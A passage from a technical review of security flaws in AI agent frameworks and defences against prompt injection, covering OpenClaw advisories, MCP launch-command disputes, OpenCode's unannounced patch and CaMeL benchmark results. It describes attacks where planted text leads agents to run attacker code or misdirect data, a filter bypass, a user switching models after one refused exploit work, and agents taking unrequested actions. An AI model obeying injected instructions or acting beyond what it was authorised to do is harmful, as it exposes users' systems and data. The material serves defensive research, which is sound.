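Sixteen of the 20 combinations repaired no flaws in at least one of three categories: generated queries, tool actions and displayed output. Those categories contain only seven, seven and four flaws, respectively, so a score of zero means less than it would in a larger category. Newer models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-5.2-Codex.

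#### OpenClaw's 470 advisories

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. It gained more than 100,000 stars on GitHub within weeks in early 2026. Between January 31 and April 15, people filed 470 security advisories against it, about six a day. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts these advisories by the part of the program at fault and compares the result with a February snapshot.

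| Part of OpenClaw | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway that connects the other parts | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Links to messaging apps | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Filter for shell commands | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Code that carries out tool calls | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container for running tools | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plug-ins and add-on skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text given to the model | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
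| Everything else | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |

Only 11 advisories (2.3%) concern the text that the model reads, while half concern the gateway and the links to messaging apps. One recurring cause in the second group is that OpenClaw identified trusted senders by details that a sender could change on the messaging platform, such as names, and each of its 15 adapters did its own checking. Prompt injection can still help an attacker reach a flaw listed elsewhere in the table, so the 2.3% does not measure how many attacks involve it.

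The command filter's 77 advisories fit what happened to filters elsewhere, since it also tried to identify a command from its text.

### What ordinary scanners overlook

Two tests suggest that standard security scanners miss most of these flaws, so developers probably can't estimate how common they are by scanning thousands of projects.

Zhang and colleagues, who audited the source code of local agents, collected 446 OpenClaw advisories. They wrote search rules based on the earlier 229 and tested the rules on the later 217. The code scanners CodeQL and Semgrep, using their own standard rules, found 13.8% and 21.7% of the later flaws. The new rules raised these figures to 75.1% and 66.8%.

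Testing the rules on later advisories helps guard against rules that only fit old cases, but the earlier and later advisories came from the same project, so the rules may do worse on code by other developers. They also flag a lot of harmless code in live projects, and somebody has to check the results by hand.

In *AGENT AUDIT*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) tested their own scanner on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep found 10, or 24%, close to its result on OpenClaw. Some of the flaws Semgrep missed were in MCP server settings files, which it doesn't interpret, so that part of the comparison was bound to favour the new scanner. The new scanner follows data only within a single function, so in a large framework it could miss chains like LLMSmith's, which usually crossed several functions.

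The researchers assembled the 42 flaws themselves, so the test measures detection and can't show how often such flaws occur.

#### Flaws inherited from other software

An agent can also be vulnerable through the libraries it uses, and advisories for those libraries don't appear under the agent's name. In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 52 known flaws in 49 open-source projects that agents and their tools depend on. For each flaw, they ran a complete agent task with an input chosen to trigger it.

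The flaw took effect in 51 cases. In 32 of them, the consequences appeared in the text given to the model, for example as the contents of a file that the tool should not have read. In 15 others, the consequences appeared in the tool's result, but the agent's software removed them before they reached the model. In the last four, they stayed inside the underlying program, so someone watching only the agent's conversation would have missed them.

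Ji and colleagues deliberately created the right conditions for each flaw and did not try to estimate how often those conditions occur in normal use, so the figure of 51 out of 52 doesn't mean that almost every outdated library is dangerous. They later built an analysis tool, OSCAR, to identify such effects automatically.

### Why advisory counts mislead

The number of advisories depends on how many people are looking for flaws. One coordinated audit produced 73 of OpenClaw's advisories, and hundreds more followed as the project became famous and its reporting process improved. Attention also shifts between parts of a project. The command filter had the largest share of OpenClaw's advisories in February but only the third largest in April, although its total had grown by 31.

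Some developers also disclose many more flaws than others. OpenClaw's developers are willing to issue hundreds of advisories, whereas a commercial vendor may fix flaws without announcing them. A long list of advisories can therefore reflect honest disclosure as well as bad code.

CVE numbers don't match flaws one to one. LLMSmith and AgentFuzz together found 54 flaws, for which the researchers reported 36 CVE numbers, while a single weakness in PALChain has three. Adding up records from several databases increases the overcounting. Ma and colleagues retrieved 3,790 records from three databases, 31% more than the number of distinct vulnerabilities.

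Severity scores are also misleading because each is calculated for an assumed deployment. LangChain's table-reading agents are rated 9.8 whether they run on a public website or a researcher's laptop. Individual scores don't show what flaws can do in combination, as with LangGraph. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three OpenClaw flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together let an attacker without a login run code on the host.

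### Shares of projects, but no general rate

Four of the studies examined a defined group of projects and reported how many had a flaw:

| Source | Projects examined | Projects affected | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 11 frameworks | 10 | RCE, or unrestricted access to files |
| AgentFuzz | 20 web-based agents | 14 | A prompt that triggered a dangerous operation |
| Lee and colleagues | 8 coding agents | 5 | Commands run without the user's approval |
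| Ananto and colleagues | 273 MCP servers | 118 | Any of the seven kinds of bug, mostly less serious than RCE |

In each of the first three studies, most of the agents and frameworks examined had a serious flaw, even though one team traced code, another fuzzed running programs and the third worked largely by hand. The GuardFall survey of command filters had a similar result. Together, these results are good evidence that such flaws were widespread among popular projects when the researchers looked, but weaker evidence about agents in general, because none of the three teams drew a random sample. Even a random sample of eight with five failures would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

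The MCP figure is consistent with them. Many MCP servers do one narrow job that doesn't require running code, such as looking up a paper, while agent frameworks often include a tool for running code.

The number of published vulnerabilities per component doesn't give a stable rate either. Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 records, or about 12.6 per component. The older collection they cite has 1,229 vulnerabilities across 3,373 components, or fewer than 0.4 per component. The difference reflects which components each team included more than the quality of the code.

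None of these studies seems to give a rate per line of code. LLMSmith's results allow a very rough rate per file for two frameworks. LangChain had five flaws in about 1,600 Python files, or one per 320, and LlamaIndex had two in 440, or one per 220. With so few flaws, the difference is too small to rank the two. Size may also be the wrong basis for comparison, because most of those files have nothing to do with running code, while a tiny library can be mostly about that. Pandas-llm, which had 18 stars on GitHub, had two flaws on LLMSmith's list, as many as LlamaIndex.

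## Why new frameworks repeat known mistakes

In August and September 2025, researchers reported that a malicious MCP server could run code on a user's computer during sign-in. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58062* (2025) records the flaw in openmcp-client, an add-on for a code editor, and Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) describes it in coding agents including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. A year later, the security company Pillar found the same kind of flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent with more than 218,000 stars on GitHub.

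A remote MCP server that requires a login sends the client the address of a sign-in page, which the client opens in a browser. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* warns about third-party helpers that open the browser, but notes that those built into languages such as Python are generally safe. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenCode's helper passed the address to PowerShell, a Windows command shell, without quoting it properly, so PowerShell could run part of the address as a command.

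Anyone who had read the 2025 reports would have known where to look for this flaw. But its return doesn't show whether OpenCode's developers missed those reports or never thought about how a small helper opens a browser. Most explanations of why these flaws recur are similarly incomplete, because records of the mistakes often don't include the reasons for them.

### Running code is a selling point

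LangChain's developers have documented one cause. In July 2023, they announced that they had moved every component with a CVE into a new package, `langchain_experimental` (LangChain, 2023). They warned that a model could write code that deletes files, by accident or because of prompt injection. They also described writing and running code as one of the things the library was meant to make possible, and hoped the new package would let them accept experimental features faster.

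Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes a LangChain code change in which developers said they were deprecating several agents that run Python, but actually moved them to the experimental directory. The move protected people who installed only the main package. Those who wanted the feature still got an interpreter, and researchers had less reason to examine it because LangChain's 2024 bounty rules offered no payment for flaws in experimental code.

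Demand for code execution explains PALChain and CodeAgent, but not Semantic Kernel's city filter or vLLM's tool-call parser, neither of which needed an interpreter.

### Easy defaults and public prototypes

Unsafe defaults are also well documented. Langflow logged every visitor in as a superuser. Early versions of OpenCode automatically started a web server that accepted commands without a login, even from websites the user visited. Strobes' *CVE-2026-22812* gives that flaw a severity score of 8.8.

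The usual explanation is that developers want a newcomer's first attempt to work without setup. In a Hacker News discussion of the OpenCode flaw, one programmer argued that wide-open programs spread faster because they forgive users' mistakes. That is plausible, but it's a conjecture about motives. Langflow's developers seem to have known the risk of their default setting, since a warning in the code said to use it only in development.

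Skipping the login matters much less on a server that only its developer can reach. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), gives the example of a simple weather tool that somebody deploys without restrictions and later adapts to handle sensitive data. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* counted more than 915 Langflow servers on the public internet, although it describes Langflow as designed for local use. Pluto Security found 179 exposed MCP deployments, 147 of which accepted requests without a login.

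These counts show that unprotected servers are online, but not how they got there. Some operators may have meant theirs to be public from the start, and some of the servers may be researchers' decoys. The NSA's weather tool is a hypothetical example, so the common explanation that prototypes grew into public services is still partly a guess.

### Arguments that look like internal data

The framework receives a tool call as a set of named arguments, much like the values one part of a program passes to another. A developer could easily forget that a stranger may have influenced those arguments. Microsoft's criticism of code that trusts this data is accurate, but it doesn't show what the developers were thinking.

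The explanation fits LangChain's `lc` flaw well, because the application had saved the dangerous data itself. It fits Semantic Kernel badly, because the developers expected hostile text in the filter and wrote a validator to catch it, but underestimated attackers. It doesn't apply to Langflow, whose open endpoints ran code that came from ordinary web requests rather than model output.

### Teams new to security reports

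Researchers emailed OpenCode about its open web server on November 17, 2025, and got no reply. thdxr later explained that they had used an unmonitored address from a different repository. The main repository had no proper instructions for reporting a flaw, and the team was receiving hundreds of issues a day. thdxr wrote that the episode showed "my own inexperience".

This is good evidence for why reports go unanswered, but weaker evidence for why the flaws exist. Microsoft has plenty of security experience, yet its framework evaluated a city name as code. IBM owns Langflow, yet OX Security waited from January 11 to March 18, 2026 for a direct acknowledgement of its report. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* criticises the three companies for not disclosing the flaws publicly.

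The volume of reports would strain an experienced team too. LangChain's current reporting programme had received 190 submissions by early December 2026 and accepted 25 of them. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, counted about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. He can't ignore them, because about three quarters contain something that needs attention.

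### Who should check a launch command

Some maintainers say a framework isn't at fault for running what an application tells it to run. Researchers and developers argued about this most publicly in the case of MCP launch commands, which specify the program a client starts as a local tool server.

MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to add MCP to their programs, run whatever command they receive. OX Security contacted Anthropic, which created MCP, on January 7, 2026 and asked it to restrict this. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author also promotes a security tool, reproduces replies from Anthropic and others. Anthropic wrote, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". LangChain said that application authors must validate untrusted input. FastMCP, another library for building with MCP, said that starting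 a process was the intended design. The maker of the code editor Cursor pointed out that users have to approve changes to their MCP settings.

According to the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, someone who starts a local server has already chosen to run its code, so "a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". A filter in the SDK can't prevent that. The application, unlike the SDK, also has the information needed to distinguish a command written by a developer from one a visitor typed into a web form.

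OX Security responds that most applications don't make that check. Its researchers reported more than 30 flaws caused by this design and ran commands on six live commercial services. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) reports that few developers had tried to filter launch commands, and that those who did had missed ways around their filters. Hundreds of teams must now each get this right, but a safeguard in the SDK would reach every application that installed the update.

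OX Security's largest figures overstate the problem. It cites more than 150 million downloads, apparently the total for three packages. One of them, FastMCP, also installs the official SDK, so the same installation can count twice. Many of those downloads must also be in programs where outsiders can't choose the command. The figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is an estimate, and flyingpenguin reports that OX confirmed 7,374.

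#### What a change to the SDK could do

Flowise, a visual agent builder, allowed only certain programs in launch commands and stripped out special characters. OX's researchers bypassed this in one step, because an approved launcher had an option for running other commands. They present the case as proof that developers can't solve the problem on their own, and one of their proposals was for the SDK to block dangerous programs such as shells. The same launcher could get around that list too, so moving the filter into a shared library would make it easier to update but no stronger.

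A better proposal from OX is for the developer to define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. This would stop a stranger from using a web form to run a program of their choice. It would suit a hosted service but frustrate code editor users who want to add any server they like.

Anthropic declined to change the design and updated its security guidance to advise caution. By then it was no longer the protocol's sole steward, because MCP had moved to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* says it is fair to hold developers responsible for what they build, and notes that GitHub's installation resisted OX's tests. Careful developers can therefore use the design safely, but the 30 or more reports suggest that many won't.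 That is a good reason to change the default, even if the SDK isn't to blame for each flaw.

#### Asking the user

Cursor's argument depends on users knowing what they are approving. In July 2025, Delimarsky's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* proposed a rule, now part of the MCP standards, that requires clients with one-click installation to show users the exact command and its arguments and get their consent. Delimarsky concedes that some users will approve malicious commands anyway.

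Even a careful user can't check settings that an approval dialog hides. Oasis Security's *Envade* describes a flaw in the editor Visual Studio Code, whose dialog for installing a server displayed five fields but saved five more without showing them (CVE-2026-41613). An attacker could use the hidden fields to add an environment setting that made the server run the attacker's code the next time it started. The editor Windsurf didn't ask for approval by default, so a planted instruction could make its agent add a server to the settings and run it (CVE-2026-30615).

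Settings can also come from someone other than the user. Check Point Research reported a vulnerability in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent, that let a repository redirect the agent to settings stored in that repository. Codex then ran the launch command in those settings without asking the user. OpenCode's security policy puts malicious settings files out of scope because users control their own configuration, but that reasoning fails when the file comes with a project someone else wrote.

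### Flags for dangerous features

As a compromise, OX Security also proposed that the SDK accept arbitrary commands only if the developer set `allow_unsafe_command_execution` to true. LangChain already has similar flags, such as `allow_dangerous_code` and `allow_dangerous_paths`. They prevent developers from enabling a risky feature by accident, and they give reviewers a conspicuous name to search for.

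Such flags also shift responsibility to whoever turns them on. LangChain's current reporting rules exclude flaws that appear only when a developer relaxes a secure default. Under a proposed text for LangChain's threat model, developers who opt in to Jinja2 templates "accept the residual sandbox bypass risk". OpenCode's developers responded to the open web server by making it optional. A user who turns it on without setting a password sees a warning, but the server still runs with no login. Under OpenCode's policy, "any functionality it provides is not a vulnerability".

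A project's rules about which reports are in scope affect which flaws enter the public record. Langroid's developers published an advisory for the `full_eval` escape with a severity score of 10, although an application's developer had to enable that option first. Under rules like LangChain's, the same report might have been out of scope.

A flag like `allow_dangerous_code` is reasonable when the person who sets it also bears the risk. Langflow's developers set it to true for all their users, who never saw the warning. OX's proposed flag could fail in the same way, because Langflow lets users enter launch commands and its developers would have to set the flag for that feature to work. The proposed flag would help developers more if they never meant to accept commands.

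LangChain's *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*, a code change from 2023, calls sandboxing Python and SQL "a very hard problem". It says proper isolation has to sit outside the Python process and is therefore the user's responsibility. The technical point is right, but a newcomer who copies an example and opts in still has to supply the hardest part.

### OpenCode's unannounced patch

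Disputes over responsibility also affect what users hear about a fix. Pillar privately reported OpenCode's sign-in flaw at the end of August 2026. About a month later Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, confirmed receiving the report but said that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", meaning the attacks it tries to prevent. It still fixed the flaw on September 28, in version 1.18.33, but without a CVE or an advisory.

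Pillar, which rates the flaw 9.8, published its findings on October 19. Until then, companies running the vulnerable versions (1.0.137 to 1.18.32) on Windows had no public warning. Vulnerability scanners couldn't detect the flaw either, because they compare installed software with published records and there was no record of it.

The change was also easy to misread. Version 1.18.33 added a check on the type of address the server sent, but a malicious address can also begin with `https`. Pillar says the crucial change was updating the browser helper, which now quotes the address correctly. A developer who noticed only the new check and copied it into another agent would have left that agent vulnerable.

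Anomaly's threat model is harder to defend for this flaw than for a local tool server. A user who starts a local server has chosen to run its code, but a remote server runs on somebody else's machine and should not be able to run code on the user's. MCP's own policy makes this distinction, excluding some attacks between a client and a local server but keeping a report in scope if an attacker can reach the faulty SDK code over a remote connection.

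Developers have some reasonable arguments for fixing flaws without announcing them. Attackers can learn from an advisory which versions to look for, and often how to attack them, while many users take days or weeks to upgrade. If most copies of a program update themselves, fewer remain vulnerable with each day that the advisory is delayed. Developers also make many small security improvements, and an alert for each one would make the urgent alerts easier to miss.

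An open-source patch is public even if nobody announces it. Attackers can compare the old code with the new, while most users rely on an alert to learn about it. A quiet fix therefore works only as long as attackers don't notice it or can't work out what it repaired.

### Exploits from a rumour

AI agents are making both much easier. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, relays a report by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. About ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving path traversal attempts. He wrote that such a discussion normally takes a few days and that releasing the fix within a week or two is reasonable.

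Automated scanners send such requests to websites all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's experiment is more persuasive. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's finding that his agents could locate the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public patch was available. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

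If a capable attacker can find a flaw from a rough description, leaving the word "security" out of a release note won't delay them for long. Long embargoes, in which everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret until a fix is ready, also become riskier. Researchers reported two critical PHP flaws on August 24, 2026, and the fixes came out 58 days later, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces. The secret leaked shortly before the release, and exploits were circulating the night before.

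InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Madhavapeddy's conclusion that projects need to patch and release faster. But CVE numbers are taking longer to assign. Craig-Wood says GitHub used to assign one to an rclone advisory in two or three days, but by August 2026 it took three to four weeks, so he releases fixes with "CVE-PENDING" in the notes.

A missing CVE number therefore doesn't prove that a developer is hiding something. But a developer can publish a short notice with the fix, stating which versions are vulnerable and how urgently users should upgrade, and add the technical details later. Anomaly could have done this on September 28 without admitting that malicious MCP servers were its responsibility.

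## Designs that keep untrusted text away from interpreters

Developers can prevent many of these flaws by treating the model's output as data that no interpreter ever reads as code. Most of the methods for doing this are older than language models.

### The hotel search without `eval`

Semantic Kernel's hotel search (CVE-2026-26030) pasted a city into a line of Python and evaluated it. In a safer version, the model supplies a field, an operator and a value as separate arguments. For a search in Paris, these are `city`, `equals` and "Paris". The developer writes the code for the comparison in advance:

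```python
import operator

FIELDS = {"city": lambda hotel: hotel.city,
          "stars": lambda hotel: hotel.stars}
OPERATORS = {"equals": operator.eq, "at least": operator.ge}

def matches(hotel, field, op, value):
    return OPERATORS[op](FIELDS[field](hotel), value)
```

If the model supplies an unlisted field or operator, the search stops with an error. The value never becomes part of a program, so the search only compares L'Aquila as text with each hotel's city. An attacker who controls all three arguments can change which hotels appear but can't run code.

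The list of fields also protects private data. Suppose each record includes the lowest price the hotel would accept. If the model could search by that field, an attacker could work out the price, even if the agent never displayed it, by asking whether it was at least 50, then at least 75, and so on.

The same design works with a database. Fixed code sends the value as a query parameter and picks the column name from its own list, because a parameter can't hold a column name. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests a stricter version, in which the developer writes whole queries in advance and the model only fills in the placeholders.

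This design is less flexible. A developer can let the model combine several conditions with "and" and "or", which covers most hotel searches, but a user who wants hotels where breakfast costs less than a tenth of the room price has to wait for the developer to write new code. Semantic Kernel's developers replaced structured conditions with lambdas, which can express almost anything.

### Evaluators for a small part of a language

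If users need formulas, the developer can write a small evaluator instead of calling `eval`. It parses the formula into an AST and evaluates each node itself. At a plus sign, for example, it works out both sides and adds them. It stops if it reaches a kind of node the developer wrote no code for.

A small evaluator computes the formula's result itself, whereas Semantic Kernel's repaired filter still passes approved text to `eval`. If the evaluator's developer forgets to support a kind of syntax, some harmless formulas fail, but no extra code runs.

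IPython, an interactive Python shell, uses an evaluator of this kind to suggest completions while someone types. IPython's *Module: core.guarded_eval* lists five settings, from `forbidden`, which evaluates nothing, to `dangerous`, which calls the ordinary `eval`. The three in between use the restricted evaluator, which doesn't carry out assignments, deletions, imports, loops, or function and class definitions.

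Despite these restrictions, IPython warns that the evaluator "does not give guarantees on protection from malicious code execution". It is meant to prevent accidental side effects while it works with the user's real Python objects. Any evaluator that can look up attributes and call functions on such objects may let an attacker follow the links between them, as in the attack on Semantic Kernel.

A calculator needs neither attributes nor arbitrary function calls, so its developer can leave both out. It still needs limits on time and on the size of numbers, because a short formula with large powers can keep a processor busy for hours. If the developer keeps adding features, the calculator will eventually reproduce much of Python, including its security risks.

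### Programs, files and databases

Passing a program's arguments in a list, without a shell, prevents shell injection. The program still interprets its own options, though, and some of these can run further commands. Many programs treat any argument that starts with a hyphen as an option. The developer can reject untrusted values that start with a hyphen or, where the program supports it, put a double hyphen before them to mark the end of the options. Windows batch files need extra care because Windows runs them through its command shell, which interprets the arguments again.

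Lists of forbidden commands are a poor substitute for keeping untrusted text away from interpreters. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

#### File paths

A file path can contain `..` or pass through a symbolic link, a file system entry that points to another location. The program should therefore resolve the path to its real location before comparing it with the permitted directory. It also has to compare whole folder names, because a check for paths that start with `/srv/reports` would accept `/srv/reports-old` too.

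Microsoft fixed Semantic Kernel's download helper with .NET's `Path.GetFullPath()`, which resolves `..` sequences but doesn't follow symbolic links. On its own, it wouldn't stop an attacker who could create a link inside a permitted directory.

A file can also change after the check. An attacker might replace an ordinary folder with a link just before the program writes to it. Rashidi describes a benchmark of 66 tasks that tests whether agents act on information that has changed since they checked it. Three defences together reduced the share of runs with this flaw only from 12% to 8%.

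For uploads, the program can avoid most of this by choosing the file name itself. It saves the upload under a random name in a folder that only the program can change, and keeps the original file name as a label. Users can no longer choose where the file goes, but few of them need to.

#### Saved objects

JSON can represent text, numbers, lists and named values, and reading it doesn't call functions. A developer who stores an agent's state in JSON has to write separate code to rebuild each kind of object, which takes more work than letting Python's pickle format save everything automatically.

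Using JSON is not enough by itself. LangChain's `lc` flaw occurred in JSON data because the loading function treated certain entries as instructions for building objects. The loader must look up functions or classes named in the data only if they are on a short list that the developer has checked. Even then, someone who can alter a saved conversation can add a false message, which the model may follow.

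#### Database accounts

A database account limited to reading the relevant tables would have stopped the Langroid attack from starting a program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think generated SQL needs a sandbox less than generated Python does, partly because databases have their own such access controls.

A restricted database account doesn't stop the model from showing one customer another customer's records if the account can read both. Some databases can limit an account to certain rows, but someone has to maintain those rules. An agent that updates records also needs a second account with more rights.

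### Reviewed tools and logged-in callers

Semantic Kernel exposed its download helper to the model because of one misplaced attribute. A tool registry, a single list of every function the model may call, makes such a mistake easier to notice. A reviewer approves each change to the list, and an automatic test compares the list with the tools the framework sends to the model. The test would have failed as soon as the download helper appeared among those tools.

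The review should cover arguments as well as functions, because an injected instruction can't alter an argument that the model never supplies. For example, an agent that saves charts may let the model choose a title, while the program fills in the destination folder and the customer's account number.

A registry takes some work to maintain, and it doesn't establish whether the user wanted a particular call. Rashidi describes an experiment on coding agents with no attacker involved. When researchers removed the prompt's sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions, all of which it had permission to take, rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

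Direct requests to the framework's server bypass the model and its registry, so the server should require a login for every endpoint unless the developer has listed an exception. AutoGen Studio's login code instead skipped the login check for a whole group of addresses. A developer can test for this flaw by calling every endpoint without a login and confirming that only the listed exceptions accept the request.

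AutoJack showed why this rule has to include endpoints on localhost. A local tool can require a login without inconveniencing the developer if it creates a random key when it starts and includes the key in the link it opens for them. Microsoft also advises people to run AutoGen Studio behind a proxy that checks logins on every path, instead of relying on the framework's own login modes.

Even when a login is required, an agent running under the developer's account may be able to read the key, and a logged-in user may have more permissions than they should, as in Paperclip.

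### Limiting what injected text can cause

All these measures apply only when the developer can avoid running the model's output as code. An agent that analyses data or writes software has to run that output, so its developer also needs to control whose text can influence the code.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can reliably resist prompt injection. They propose giving up some generality instead. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Their six patterns apply this rule more or less strictly:

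| Pattern | How the agent works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | If it is in the request itself, lead the model to pick the wrong action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any untrusted text | Alter the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
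| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for its own document wrong |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, and another reads untrusted text without any tools | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and the second model | Falsify values that the program uses |
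| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal |

The choice of design depends on the task. One of the paper's case studies is an assistant that sorts files on a computer. If it has a shell, any file it reads could contain instructions that lead it to run an attacker's code. Fixing the plan in advance gives partial protection, because a plan that only finds and moves files could still put private documents on a public network drive.

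A better design gives each file to a separate model that can only answer with one of a few categories. Ordinary code then moves the file. Text in a malicious file can cause that file to be put in the wrong folder, but it can't affect how the assistant treats other files. The design doesn't suit tasks that require comparing files or taking an unexpected next step.

#### Planning before reading the data

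Fixing the plan in advance is especially useful for an agent that writes code to answer questions about a database. In the Langroid attack, a hostile customer complaint could enter the prompt and influence the next query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that writes its query and its Python analysis before it sees any records. The records then go directly to the finished program and no model reads them, so a complaint can't change the code.

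The agent also cannot look at the records and decide it needs a different query. The user can still put hostile instructions in the question, so the researchers recommend running the Python in a sandbox as well.

### From two models to CaMeL

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed a way for an assistant to use untrusted text without letting that text choose actions. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Its answers go into variables, which the privileged model can pass to tools without seeing their contents.

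An injected instruction therefore can't add a tool call, as the formal analysis of the pattern in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains, but it can make an answer wrong. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives an example from Google DeepMind researchers. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. If an attacker can edit the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the unchanged plan then sends the document to the wrong person.

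The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to deal with this:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. CaMeL's own interpreter parses the program into an AST and carries out each node, like the small evaluator for formulas.
3. When the plan needs something from an email, the quarantined model extracts it and returns it in a specified form, such as an email address.
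4. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and with who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls these tags "sources" and "readers". If the program calculates one value from another, the new value keeps the old tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or blocks the call.

In the example, the policy would detect that Bob's address came from the meeting notes. It could allow the address if the user already trusts it and require approval otherwise. A similar policy could stop an agent from running Python that contains text from a web page.

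CaMeL doesn't make an unsafe tool safe. Suppose a plan takes a city from an email and passes it to Semantic Kernel's old hotel search, which used `eval`. A hostile email can then deliver its text to `eval` without changing the plan. A policy could block every city that came from an email, but then the assistant couldn't book a hotel for a meeting that someone else arranged. Replacing `eval` with a fixed comparison solves the problem without that restriction.

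### How well CaMeL works

The CaMeL paper evaluates the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks involving email, banking, Slack and travel, with hostile instructions planted in the tool results. It reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it.

Later tests found a much larger performance penalty. *SecureClaw* (2026) repeated the test on all of AgentDojo, *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) on its Slack tasks, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) on its banking tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan along the way.

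| Source | Test | Completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's designers | AgentDojo | 77% | 84% without CaMeL |
| *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo | 29 of 97 (30%) | 59 of 97 with SecureClaw's own defence |
| *Language-Based Agent Control* | Slack tasks, four models | 4 to 6 of 21 | 13 to 17 of 21 with CaMeL's policies off |
| Garby and colleagues | Banking tasks, three runs each | 18 of 48 (38%) | About twice as many with the policies off |
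| Li and colleagues | AgentDyn, four models | 0 of 60 | 10% to 60% without CaMeL |

The policies account for most of the loss in the Slack and banking tests, since turning them off restored much of the agent's usefulness. Many of those tasks, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file, require the agent to act on information from an untrusted source. A policy that blocks such actions to stop attacks also prevents the agent from completing these tasks.

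Planning in advance can itself reduce how many tasks an agent completes. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Its completion rate was on average 21.6 percentage points lower than that of agents without CaMeL, although the gap was only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. CaMeL has to write code that handles a tool's reply before seeing one, so the researchers first had to add descriptions of every tool's output. When a reply showed that an extra step was needed, an ordinary agent could take it, but CaMeL couldn't unless its plan already included that step.

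Much of this problem does not show up in AgentDojo because, according to Li and colleagues, only 6 of its 97 tasks need a new plan partway through. Their own tasks also contain helpful instructions from outside, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that defences with a fixed plan accomplish almost nothing on open-ended tasks.

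#### Attacks on CaMeL

CaMeL's record against attacks is much more consistent. None of the 629 attacks in the *SecureClaw* test succeeded, and Garby and colleagues found that it blocked every attack in the runs they completed with its policies on. No attacks succeeded on AgentDyn either, but that result means much less because an agent that never finishes a task gives an attacker little to exploit.

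Garby and colleagues also examined how much of this protection came from planning alone. In 97 of 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file that the plan for the user's task would not normally include. Planning in advance should therefore stop about two thirds of the attacks without any tags or policies.

This protection failed on one task in two trials with the policies off. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, which was in effect a new interpreter for untrusted text.

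Newer models may also resist the benchmark's attacks without added defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, but 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. The researchers caution that in a large competition, attackers who adapted to a model's defences succeeded against every leading model.

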